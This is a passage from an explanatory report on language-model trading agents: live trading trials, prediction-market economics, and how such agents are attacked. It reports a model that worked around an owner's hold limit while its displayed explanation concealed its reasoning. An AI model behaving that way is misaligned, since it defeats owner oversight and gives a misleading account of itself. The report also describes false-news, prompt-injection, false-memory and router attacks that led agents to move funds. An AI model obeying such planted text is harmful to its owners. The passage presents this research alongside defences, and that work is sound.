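| TRA | −9.21 | −10.82 | −14.74 |
| Holding bitcoin | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.63 |

Qwen was the only language model of the four and the only one to make money. On a $10,000 account, it would have gained $372 in four weeks, more than the roughly $53 it costs to run a cheap model that makes a decision every 15 minutes over that time. Holding bitcoin would have gained $1,163. Either gain would have covered an agent's bills, but both came from the rising market.

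Averaged across the four methods, the gap between the intended and the actual price was about six times as large with real money as on paper. Qwen's orders also took an average of two and a half minutes to go from decision to execution. These delays and worse prices may explain part of the difference between its 10.10 percent on paper and 3.72 percent in real trading. Chance may also have contributed, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so two accounts run by the same model can get different results.

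A four-week trial of one language model is too limited to show whether such a method has an edge. It is better evidence against relying on paper results, because the method beat bitcoin on paper but trailed it with real money.

### A paper account that beat the stock market

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study's simulated trading account started with $100,000 on 11 March 2026 and had gained 34.5 percent by 28 August, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent.

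The higher return came with much more risk. At its worst, the account was 26.8 percent below its previous peak, while the fund's largest fall was 6.3 percent. The account's Sharpe ratio was also lower than the fund's. An agent that had to withdraw money to pay its bills while the account was falling in the summer would have had less capital left for the partial recovery in August.

The system is designed to use Claude Haiku 4.5 for two agents, one that scores company news and one that judges the state of the economy. If the model's answer is missing or unusable, the system uses a fixed formula instead. The paper-trading account ran on these formulas for the whole period, so no language model influenced its trades.

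The gain came from a program that ranked about 160 shares by how much they had risen over the past one and three months, and aimed to hold the top ten. This strategy relies on momentum, the same effect that explained much of the success of the winning mutual funds Carhart studied. Over less than six months, such a concentrated bet can easily do much better or much worse than the market by chance.

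Jia and colleagues replayed the period with and without Claude to find out what it would have added. The three versions gained between 55.5 and 58.7 percent. Even the version without a model did much better than the real paper account, mostly because the replay was inaccurate. Comparing the versions with each other is more useful because they share most of the same errors, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

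In the version with the highest return, Claude decided how much cash to hold. It recommended 5 percent on nearly every date, and a rule that always held 5 percent did about as well. When the program used only Claude's scores for company news, it selected the same shares as it did without them. Jia and colleagues had given those scores very little weight, so the test can't show whether a model with more influence would have helped. But a self-funding agent that used this design could have stopped calling the model and saved the cost of the calls.

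### Mistakes in reading, remembering and following a plan

Azhang told Bloomberg that models are good at research but bad at weighing how much each piece of information matters to a share's price. They buy or sell at the wrong time, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. He thinks a model needs a sophisticated harness to have any chance, and his company is developing one for individual traders.

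Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order even though a note explained the order. A model that does this mistakes a falling price for a rising one. Nof1 solved the problem by reversing the list.

Models also had trouble following their own plans. One small Qwen model entered a trade at 4,463.70 and planned to take a 0.5 percent profit at 4,477.47, which is only 0.3 percent higher. When it later noticed the mismatch, it kept the position instead of taking the profit.

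When Nof1 temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row, the model submitted a new trading plan, which counted as a different action, and then went back to holding. Its private reasoning included complaints about the rule, but the explanation it displayed gave a neutral reason. Nobody lost money through this, but it shows that a badly designed limit can fail without an owner noticing if they read only the displayed explanation.

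On DXAP, the agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less, though this may be because losing agents had more to write about. But some of the notes were clearly harmful. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Other agents recorded income from funding payments that the simulation never made.

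Accurate records of current positions are much more useful. In *LiveOption*, where typical returns were negative in every task, hiding the portfolio from the agent roughly tripled the average largest fall in the portfolio's value. A harness can supply these records directly from the broker instead of relying on the model's memory.

Software faults can also prevent an agent's good decision from being carried out. During one 48-hour period on DXAP, 24 of 35 new positions went without the protective order the agent had requested, because the system had reached a limit on such orders and did not try again. A human trader might notice the missing stop-loss, but an agent that works alone needs a harness that opens a position only when the protection is in place.

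### Whether newer models trade better

Companies have released many stronger models since Alpha Arena's first season, but the live trials don't show whether those models trade better. Each trial used a different market and period, so a higher return in a later trial could come entirely from rising prices. Most of the trials also involved crypto or American shares, so they are only indirect evidence about trading currencies such as the euro and the yen.

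Better forecasting could improve trading results. Doug Clinton runs Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund that relies on language models, and says each new model release tends to predict company earnings better. In the firm's test for the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 percent of the time, the best score to that point. That score is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple rule, such as always guessing the more common direction, would have been right. The share price may also already reflect the expected result.

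DXRG's replay of recorded situations is a fairer comparison, because every model faced the same market at the same moments. Claude Fable 5 chose no better there than the cheaper Qwen models, but it was much more consistent. When the models had to trade, DXRG gave them each situation three times. Claude changed its choice of contract or direction in 35 percent of cases, compared with about 90 to 95 percent for the Qwen models. Consistency makes an agent easier to test, because its next run is more likely to resemble the last one, but it doesn't make the agent profitable.

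None of the live trials described here used a model released since September 2026. Nof1 has planned a second full season in which models can search the web and reason for longer, but Sina reports that it had not begun by late November. The company also plans to run longer contests and to compare models with simple strategies, such as holding the asset or following momentum. No model in these trials has yet shown that it can beat both of those strategies with real money.

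## Prediction markets: who wins there and how language models have done

Most of the models in those trials had to predict prices from other prices. On a prediction market, traders bet on questions such as who will win a Senate seat or how warm New York will be tomorrow. Forecasting these outcomes seems closer to what a language model does well. The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Pew Research Center (2026) put their combined trading volume at nearly $24 billion a month as of April 2026.

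### What a yes-or-no contract pays

A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No contract does the opposite. A price of 55 cents for Yes therefore implies a probability of about 55 percent. For a trader who buys a contract and keeps it until the outcome is known,

expected profit = own probability − price − costs

provided that the trader's probability is right. An agent that puts the chance at 60 percent and pays 55 cents expects to make 5 cents before costs. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, give Kalshi's fee for takers as 7 percent of price × (1 − price), which is 1.7 cents here. That leaves 3.3 cents, or 5.8 percent of the agent's outlay. If the chance was really 55 percent, as the price implied, the agent loses 1.7 cents per contract on average.

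Selling before the outcome costs more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction Arena* that spreads on these markets are often 2 to 5 cents. If the spread is 2 cents and the midpoint doesn't move, an agent that buys at 51 cents and sells at 49 loses 5.5 cents after both fees, more than a tenth of its stake.

Traders in prediction markets, like those in perpetual futures, lose as a group whatever they pay in fees. But prediction markets have no general rise in prices that could be mistaken for skill, so a trader's profits are alpha if they are too steady to be luck.

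### Why these markets look suited to language models

The questions on prediction markets and the rules for settling them are written in plain language, and much of the evidence is in the news. A model can read hundreds of questions a day, including many whose markets are too small to interest a large firm. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built the forecasting benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* on prediction markets partly because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

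Prediction markets appeal to a self-funding agent mainly because many contracts settle within days, so it can bet the same money repeatedly. Suppose a Yes contract has a midpoint price of 50 cents but a true chance of 55 percent. An agent that pays 51 cents plus a fee of 1.75 cents expects to make 2.25 cents, or 4.3 percent of what it paid. If it could put $1,000 a day into similar contracts that settle by the next day, it would make about $15,600 a year. That would cover a $12,000 bill from a $10,000 account, which no believable return on shares could do.

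### Who takes the money

A small group of accounts wins most of the money. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made a profit, the top 1 percent took 76.5 percent of all profits. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which uses the same records, counts 2.48 million wallets between November 2022 and March 2026. One person may use several wallets, so profits may be more concentrated among people than among wallets.

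Winners mostly posted limit orders at prices that turned out to be good, while losers took the prices that others had posted. By contrast, the slow agent in the earlier example lost money on its posted quotes because faster traders filled them. The most likely explanation for this difference is that many people who take posted prices on Polymarket are betting for fun, so they resemble the household investors whose orders market makers pay for.

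Bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes in horse racing, and *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found the same pattern on Polymarket. An agent could bet against these outcomes without any forecasting skill, but the profit would be small. If a contract priced at 5 cents pays off 4 percent of the time, betting against it earns an average of 1 cent for every 95 cents at risk. Paying half of a 2-cent spread would cancel that gain. An agent that posted prices instead of taking them would avoid the spread, but it would have to compete with established market makers. The top 1 percent of addresses that post orders account for 84.1 percent of the volume from posted orders.

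Some of the winners were lucky. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well one month tended to do slightly better the next, but they caution that this may reflect which traders stayed in the sample. They also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

Theis Ingerslev Jensen of Yale and co-authors at London Business School tried to separate skill from luck by testing whether each account won more consistently than chance could explain. Futurism's *Crowd Control* reports that 3.14 percent of Polymarket accounts passed and that a little over two-thirds lost money. According to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), the skilled accounts and the market makers together made over 30 percent of total gains. If that share was not much above 30 percent, most of the gains went to winners whose results luck could explain.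 Even the skilled group, about 54,000 accounts, probably includes some lucky ones, because a test that only one unskilled account in a hundred could pass would still let through about 17,000.

Many of the biggest winners are probably programs. *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that most profits since the start of 2025 went to a small group of high-volume traders who were likely running automated strategies. All other users together lost $131 million. Traditional bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't, which makes it attractive to professionals.

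The US midterm elections of November 2026 followed the same pattern. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit advocacy group, analysed nearly 82,000 Polymarket accounts that bet on them. The top 1 percent took 91 percent of the profits and the other 99 percent lost a total of $15 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors* puts total winnings at about $23 million, more than half of which went to 82 wallets, an average of at least $140,000 each. The group identified automated and professional accounts by their trading volume, round-the-clock activity and range of markets, but these signs don't distinguish language models from ordinary trading programs.

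Ordinary users have lost half a billion dollars on Kalshi since the exchange opened, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). CBS News reports that New York City residents lost $17.6 million there between January and 11 August 2026, while accounts that Kalshi classes as institutional won $210 million. A Kalshi spokesperson said these winners are often individuals, including solo forecasters who trade through a company. Kalshi has an interest in presenting its winners this way, but if the description is accurate, a trader doesn't have to be a large firm to make money there.

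The typical loss is tiny. Boston 25 News' *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* describes a Motley Fool analysis in which more than 82 percent of about 313,000 Polymarket wallets lost money in 2025, but the median wallet lost only 16 cents. In Pew's sample of 11,989 accounts, the average trader spent a little over $600 in six weeks and lost less than $2. That is about a third of a percent of the money spent, a much smaller share than most gamblers lose, but smaller losses leave less for an agent that has to profit from other traders' mistakes.

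### Six models with real money for 57 days

Prediction Arena, run by the company Arcada Labs, is the most direct test of whether a language model can profit from prediction markets. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Kalshi without human intervention. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, its positions and a summary of its past wins and losses. The models could search the web and keep notes. They chose from 29 series of markets, such as daily temperatures, share indices and award shows, and could put at most 15 percent of their account into any one market.

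All six lost money. From 9 February, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for questions.

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Trades on Kalshi | Settled positions won on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% |
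| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.00% (no trades) |

Grok 4.20 was the only model to make a substantial profit at any point. Its account peaked at $11,554 on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions about the weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9 percent in under six hours, when several related positions settled as losses at the same time. The 15 percent limit didn't prevent this because it applied to each market separately.

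Zhang and colleagues report an average return of −1.1 percent on Polymarket and −22.6 percent on Kalshi over the same month. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The six Kalshi accounts were down 13.8 percent on average by 14 February and 24 percent by 9 March. A 22.6 percent loss in the last month would mean they had lost almost nothing before 9 February, but Gemini's account had been falling since its second day. The true gap in returns between the platforms was probably smaller, though still large.

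Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked better markets when they could search for their own, or that Polymarket's prices may have been more favourable. A simpler possibility is that they risked less money there, since an account that stays mostly in cash can come close to breaking even. Grok 4.1 Fast didn't trade on Polymarket at all, and Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades. GLM-4.7 won only 10.5 percent of its settled positions and still lost almost nothing, which suggests that it made very small bets or bought very cheap contracts.

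### Why they lost

According to Zhang and colleagues, the accuracy of a model's first bet on a market mattered most, followed by whether the model added to its good bets. On Kalshi, being right mostly meant predicting the weather, because weather markets made up between 71 and 97 percent of each model's settled positions. Other traders can read the same public weather forecasts, so a model that looks them up on the web probably gains little advantage over the market price.

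A win rate is a poor measure of skill unless the prices paid are also known. Winning 30 percent of the time is profitable if contracts cost 20 cents each, but loses money if they cost 50. This may explain how GLM-4.7 finished first despite winning less than a third of its settled positions.

Trading costs could account for much of the losses. On a 50-cent contract with a 2-cent spread, each order costs 2.75 cents in fee and half-spread, or 5.5 percent of the price. Costs of this size would explain the six models' average loss of $4.93 per trade if the average trade was about $90. The models also closed more than half of their positions early, so they often paid these costs twice. They could place only orders that fill immediately, the kind used by the losing traders in Akey and colleagues' study. Some models may therefore have forecast about as well as the market and still lost money.

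Arora and Malpani's small replay of four Kalshi events points to the same conclusion. A weak model, gpt-4.1-nano, lost $110.62, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. But the model traded 25 times as many contracts, so it lost slightly less per contract, about 5 cents compared with about 6 for the random program.

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between models' returns and either the number of searches they ran or the amount of text they processed. Claude Opus 4.5 used the most computing and did worse than Grok 4.20, which used the least. With only six models, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from more research, but that benefit would also have to cover the cost of the extra searches.

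### Three days on paper

Four newer models joined on 6 March and traded with simulated money for three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02 percent on Polymarket, the best return of any model in the study, but made no trades on Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06 percent on Polymarket, and GPT-5.4 gained 1.22 percent on Kalshi with five trades.

These results are very weak evidence of progress. Zhang and colleagues warn that chance alone could move an account by 5 percent in three days. Gemini's gain is the best of eight results, and the four models lost an average of 0.9 percent on Polymarket and 0.7 percent on Kalshi. The simulation also filled every order, while the exchanges often rejected the live models' orders because nobody would trade at that price. Zhang and colleagues plan a full 30-day test of the newer models, which would be a fairer comparison.

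### How AI forecasts compare with market prices

Language models have become good forecasters, despite their losses in Prediction Arena. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* lists earlier results in which the best language model scored 0.136 without seeing the crowd's forecasts, slightly worse than the general public at 0.121. In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup for the first time. In these seasonal tournaments on a forecasting site, contestants compete on accuracy instead of trading.

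A trader has to forecast better than the market price, which already combines the views of people with money at stake, while a tournament entrant only has to beat the other contestants. Models still tend to forecast less accurately than the market. In *ForecastGym*, a benchmark from November 2026, the best single model scored 0.217 on its final forecasts and the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). Yang and colleagues found that models also take in new information more slowly than markets do as the outcome approaches.

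A model's forecasts can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information the price doesn't reflect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than prices on heavily traded markets but still added information when combined with them. ForecastGym found no such benefit. An average of the market's probability and the models' forecasts, with 80 percent of the weight on the market, scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

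Even a forecast that improves on the price may be too weak to trade on. Suppose the best combination of the two gives the model 20 percent of the weight. If the price is 50 cents and the model's forecast is 60 percent, the combined estimate is 52 percent. The agent's real edge is then 2 cents, less than the 2.75 cents of costs.

Competition can be strong in election markets. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied Kalshi's first month of election trading in 2024. Its prices were more accurate than every poll-based forecast of the presidential race, and betting on those forecasts against the price would have lost money. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 percent of the volume and had the highest returns. In the 2026 midterms, Kalshi and Polymarket were only about as accurate as the average of six public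 forecasting models. If prices roughly match those free forecasts, reading them wouldn't give an agent an edge either.

### Why an accurate forecaster can earn nothing

Suppose 100 events each have a 70 percent chance of happening, the midpoint price of Yes is 70 cents, and an agent correctly forecasts 70 percent for each. If it could buy one Yes contract on each event at the midpoint, it would gain 30 cents on 70 of them and lose 70 cents on the other 30, so it would break even, with $21 in gains and $21 in losses. After the fees and half-spread, it would lose about $2.47, so it would do better not to trade even though its forecasts are as good as anyone's could be.

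Small forecasting errors make matters worse by giving the agent a reason to trade against an accurate price. Suppose it forecasts 80 percent for half of these events and 60 percent for the rest. It buys Yes on the first half and No on the second, expecting to make 10 cents on each contract before costs. The true chance is still 70 percent every time, so it breaks even before costs and again loses about $2.47 after them.

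*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed the archived forecasts of Raven-Agent, an agent that had been trading on Polymarket, under five different betting rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that seemed profitable lost 10.7 percent. Betting more when the forecast was further from the price lost 55.5 percent, because the forecasts furthest from the price were often the agent's worst errors.

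The fifth rule dropped doubtful forecasts and bet a quarter of the Kelly fraction on the rest. It returned 15.9 percent, or $131 from 42 trades, the best result of five rules tested on the same small archive. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50 percent every time, so the profit probably did not come from forecasting skill. Raven-Agent's live account had made $53.92 over 20 predictions, about what qwen3.7-plus costs for a month of decisions every 15 minutes.

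Training a model to be right more often doesn't necessarily help either. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which such training made an agent more accurate but reduced its returns, and the most accurate version lost 14.8 percent. Scoring a model on correct answers rewards it for backing favourites, even when they cost more than they are worth.

### What would show that a model can beat the price

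Foresight Arena estimates that a forecaster could improve on the Brier score of a well-calibrated market by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Even that would be a large advantage in trading. If the price differs from the true probability by d, a forecaster who knows the true probability scores better by d² on average, so an improvement of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 cents per contract. A gap of 4 cents is enough to make a profit but improves the score by only 0.0016, which could easily go undetected in a benchmark with a few hundred questions.

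A record of real bets is a more direct test. A 50-cent contract that pays either $1 or nothing has a standard deviation of about 50 cents, so the t-statistic of the average profit is roughly

t ≈ (profit per contract after costs ÷ 50 cents) × √(number of independent bets)

The table shows how many equal-sized bets an agent needs for an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, assuming costs of 2.75 cents per contract.

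| Gap between true probability and price | Profit after costs | Settled bets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 0.25 cents | 160,000 |
| 4 cents | 1.25 cents | 6,400 |
| 5 cents | 2.25 cents | about 2,000 |
| 10 cents | 7.25 cents | about 190 |

The models in Prediction Arena had about 117 settled positions each, enough to detect only an edge of 9 cents or more after costs. An agent making ten independent bets a day could confirm a 5-cent gap in about seven months, far sooner than a stock trader could confirm an ordinary edge. Ten bets on tomorrow's temperature in neighbouring cities would count as only one or two independent bets, because the same weather affects them all.

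Convincing evidence would therefore be a public account with a couple of thousand unrelated bets, made with real money at the prices the agent paid. It would have to be profitable after subtracting the cost of running the model. The developer would also have to disclose every other account that ran the same system.

Thinly traded markets are the most promising place to look for such an edge. In Crane and Strumpf's data, prices did worse than a public forecast in only one group of contests, 24 House races that Kalshi listed six days before the 2024 election. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on those races and Kalshi's prices scored 0.241 (lower is better), and a trader who followed the model would have made money. The 24 contracts drew less than $250,000 in total trading, or about $10,000 each, which would be too little for a large firm but could be enough for an agent with low running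 costs.

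## How others can exploit a language-model trader

An agent that finds an edge in a thinly traded market still has to stop other people from taking its money. They can predict its next trade and trade first, plant false information in its news sources, or get it to send them its funds.

### When many agents make the same trade

Copies of one model mostly agree about a share, while people often disagree. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a laboratory market that economists use to study bubbles, and found less variety in their strategies than in people's. Training is one likely reason. Jake Nesler's agent kept returning to large, familiar companies until he overrode it. The Los Angeles Times attributes that preference to the standard financial advice in a model's training data.

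Traders who rent models from different companies may still place similar orders. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each order that the gap between price and true value could explain, and found that the remainders were correlated across models. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference.

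If the leftover part of an order has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, its average over N agents has a variance of

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of about 0.010, so ρ is about one half. The agents' errors therefore cancel no better than those of two independent traders, however many agents there are. Seven models are a small sample, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

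Agents that crowd into a trade raise the price for each other. Suppose 100 agents each see a price of $1 and decide to put $1,000 into the token from the earlier example. Its pool holds $1 million and 1 million tokens and charges no fee. The price later returns to $1 because nothing about the token has changed.

| Order of arrival | Price paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1.00 | 0.1% |
| 50th | $1.10 | 9% |
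| 100th | $1.21 | 17% |

Someone who expected the rush could buy $10,000 of tokens before it and sell them just afterwards for about $12,070, at the agents' expense.

Late buyers seem to have suffered similar losses when nearly half of DXRG's agents bought one token within an hour. Of the 908 agents that bought it on its launch day, 82 still held it when Barton and colleagues checked. Of those 82, 89 percent were losing money, and the average loss was 20.1 percent. The other 826 had already sold, and some may have made a profit.

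Nobody seems to have measured how much traders earn by deliberately betting against language-model agents. The bot that traded around three predictable wallets on Base made only $206. *Agentic Trading* describes it as plausible that similar agents would all sell at once, but notes a lack of studies of their effect on markets at scale.

A slippage limit is the simplest protection here too. If every agent in the example refused to pay more than $1.02, only about the first ten would buy, and the others would avoid a losing trade.

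### False news

Language-model traders are also easy to mislead. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave an agent real market data for 15 American shares and added one false item at a time to its news. In the main test, which used the older model GPT-4o-mini, the false item changed the agent's decision 62 percent of the time. Text that tried to give the agent orders, the attack most security tests cover, succeeded only 14 percent of the time. In 150 repeat runs with nothing added, the decision never changed.

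The difference makes sense, because the agent is instructed to act on news, and a false report looks like news. The agent reacted strongly to how authoritative an item sounded and did little to check whether it was true. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines didn't weaken the effect of the false one.

Stronger models were only somewhat harder to fool. On five of the most effective false items, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44 percent and GPT-5 in 45 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labeled as suspicious, but changed its decision 46 percent of the time when the item looked like an ordinary headline. A test that labels its false items can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

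In their other study, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares of a company and sometimes received an unsourced report that the company was in trouble. Luna sold in 77 percent of those cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole position.

Luna was more careful with some famous hoaxes. It almost always held its shares after seeing a false report posted by hackers from the Associated Press's account in 2013, and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases when it saw the original wording, but in 96 percent after the researchers changed one name. It apparently recognised the old hoax but had not learned to doubt new ones. Tests that rely on well-known hoaxes would therefore overestimate how well the model resists false news.

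### What a false report costs the agent

A single false news item usually costs little, because one unnecessary trade is as likely to gain as to lose. Wang and Saxena tested an agent on two months of past prices for six shares, giving it $10,000 and letting it borrow another $10,000. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off on average. Repeated false good news left it $1,309 better off, mostly because one share happened to rise, but made the largest fall in its portfolio's value 7.9 percentage points deeper. Each false good-news item led the agent to commit at least $16,000, so its result depended on the market rather than its strategy.

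Other experiments found larger losses. Wang and Saxena cite work by Rizvani and colleagues in which one day of altered headlines lowered a trading system's yearly return by up to 17.7 percentage points. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) found that planted social-media posts sharply reduced Sharpe ratios in a backtest.

The danger grows when many agents read the same report. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents each held 300 shares. A false headline reached about 93 percent of them, and most of those agents sold within four minutes. The price fell by almost 10 percent and then recovered, but the agents' owners lost 5.2 percent of their holdings. On $10,000 that is $520, about what three years of hourly decisions by qwen3.7-plus would cost. The fall was too gradual to trigger the trading pause that American exchanges use.

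The simulated share was thinly traded, so the same 400 agents would barely move the share price of a company like Apple. But an agent is most likely to find an edge in small companies that few others follow, where a false report moves the price more and there are fewer sources to check it against.

Ross and colleagues found that adding language-model traders to a simulated market made prices more accurate when the models were given the share's true value. In a market made up entirely of these traders, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the baseline when all of them received false commentary that this value was too high.

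### Hidden instructions and false memories

An attacker who controls an agent's wallet can take its money directly, without waiting for a bad trade. One way to gain that control is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as information. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this on ElizaOS, a framework for crypto agents whose bots together managed over $25 million. They used a reply on the social network X to make an agent send them a small amount of real ether.

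ElizaOS took the sensible precaution of hiding the wallet's private keys from the model. The money was still at risk because the model could still make transfers through the wallet software.

A warning in the agent's instructions stopped this simple attack but did not stop one that used false memories. ElizaOS stored its conversations in one database and read them before acting. The researchers planted a false record through the chat service Discord, and the agent later used it when handling a different person's payment on X. The agent treated the record as part of its own history and had no independent way to check it.

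The researchers then built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models tested, but false memory attacks succeeded against it in 55.1 percent of cases. The benchmark starts with the false memory already in place, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could plant one. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

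*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) disturbed one part of a trading agent at a time, including its record of what it owned. Small changes could lead the agent to put far too much money into one position and suffer large losses.

### Thefts from real agents

The best-known theft involved aixbt, an AI agent that posts commentary about crypto markets. In March 2025 it sent about 55 ether to an attacker, worth roughly $100,000 according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The agent's account posted that it had "got baited". The agent's maintainer said someone had broken into its control panel and queued two replies there, and that nobody had tricked the model.

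Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports both versions. The maintainer's version is more believable because the agent also gave the wrong amount, though the maintainer has a reason to protect the product's reputation. If the maintainer is right, the theft was mainly a failure of ordinary account security, because a model that follows commands from its owner's control panel is working as intended. A spending limit outside the model could still have reduced the loss.

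A cryptocurrency theft in 2026 depended largely on how models read text. Bankr carries out crypto trades from plain-language messages and creates a wallet for every X account that uses it, including the account of xAI's assistant Grok. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* explains that an attacker got Grok to decode a disguised message and post the result, which Bankr's bot accepted as a payment order. Bankr had once blocked commands from Grok's replies but left the block out of its latest version. The theft was therefore partly Grok's failure and partly Bankr's, because its payment system accepted a public post as authorisation.

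| Incident | Loss | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| aixbt, March 2025 | About $100,000 | Account security, according to its maintainer |
| Grok's Bankr wallet, 2026 | About $200,000, of which 80% came back | The model and the payment system's design |
| 14 Bankr wallets, May 2026 | At least $170,000 | Disputed |

The cause of the third theft is unclear. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed the link between Grok and Bankr's bot. One victim saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys. The loss estimate comes from The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026).

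Even a model that makes no mistakes can lose money through a dishonest supplier. Many developers reach models through routers, which pass requests on to several model companies, sometimes at a lower price. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances) describes a University of California study of 428 routers. Nine inserted malicious code into the agents' commands, and one took ether from a researcher's wallet. Eight of the nine were among the 400 free routers, so an agent that uses a free router to save money could lose far more than it saves.

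### What protection costs

The most reliable defence against theft is a limit that the model can't change. An agent with bills of $12,000 a year spends about $33 a day, so its wallet could cap payments at $40 a day and allow them only to its hosting company. Even an attacker with full control of the model then couldn't transfer the money elsewhere. The wallet would also have to restrict which tokens the agent can buy, because otherwise an attacker could sell the agent a worthless one.

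These limits hardly slow down trading, but they reduce the agent's independence. It may need to change hosting companies or move to a new exchange, and someone has to approve the new address. If the agent can do this alone, an attacker can persuade it to approve the attacker's address; otherwise, it depends on a person. Patlan and colleagues note that removing the agent's ability to send funds is safer still, but makes it impractical for many trading tasks.

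Separate signing requires a second party to approve a transaction before it takes effect. A person might notice a strange payment, but would be too slow for trades that last minutes. A second language model is faster, but the same false text may mislead it too. A simple program that checks the address, token and amount is fast and can't be swayed by false text, so it suits routine orders. A person can review the rare exceptions.

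Checking the news takes more time and more model calls. Wang and Saxena compared several ways of dividing a trading decision among copies of GPT-4o-mini. The call counts below assume one call each time a copy gives its view.

| Arrangement | Decisions that false news changed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One trader | 75% | 1 |
| News analyst, risk reviewer, trader | 28% | 3 |
| Three separate analysts, a summariser, trader | 9% | 5 |
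| Three analysts who debate, trader | 74% | At least 7 |

Debate gave almost no protection because the analysts convinced each other that the false story was true. The separate analysts worked much better but needed five times as many calls, which would raise a bill of $695 a year to about $3,475. The test also included very few ordinary trades, so it can't show how many good trades the extra caution would prevent.

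Waiting for a second, independent source protects against a false report that only one outlet carries. In the simulated market, this check eliminated the false headline's effect, but when it failed for half of the 400 agents, at least 88 percent of runs still crashed. Waiting would make an agent that trades in the first minutes after an announcement miss its opportunity, but would hurt less if the agent trades on the slower drift Lopez-Lira and Tang found. News about obscure companies may have no second source.

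Fixed rules on orders limit the damage when other checks fail. If a false report leads an agent to buy $16,000 of shares that then fall by 9 percent, it loses $1,440, but with a cap of $2,000 per position it loses $180. The cap also limits its gains when it is right. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fixed checks designed to enforce market rules. One check reduced the share of a buying task that Haiku completed by only 3 percentage points.

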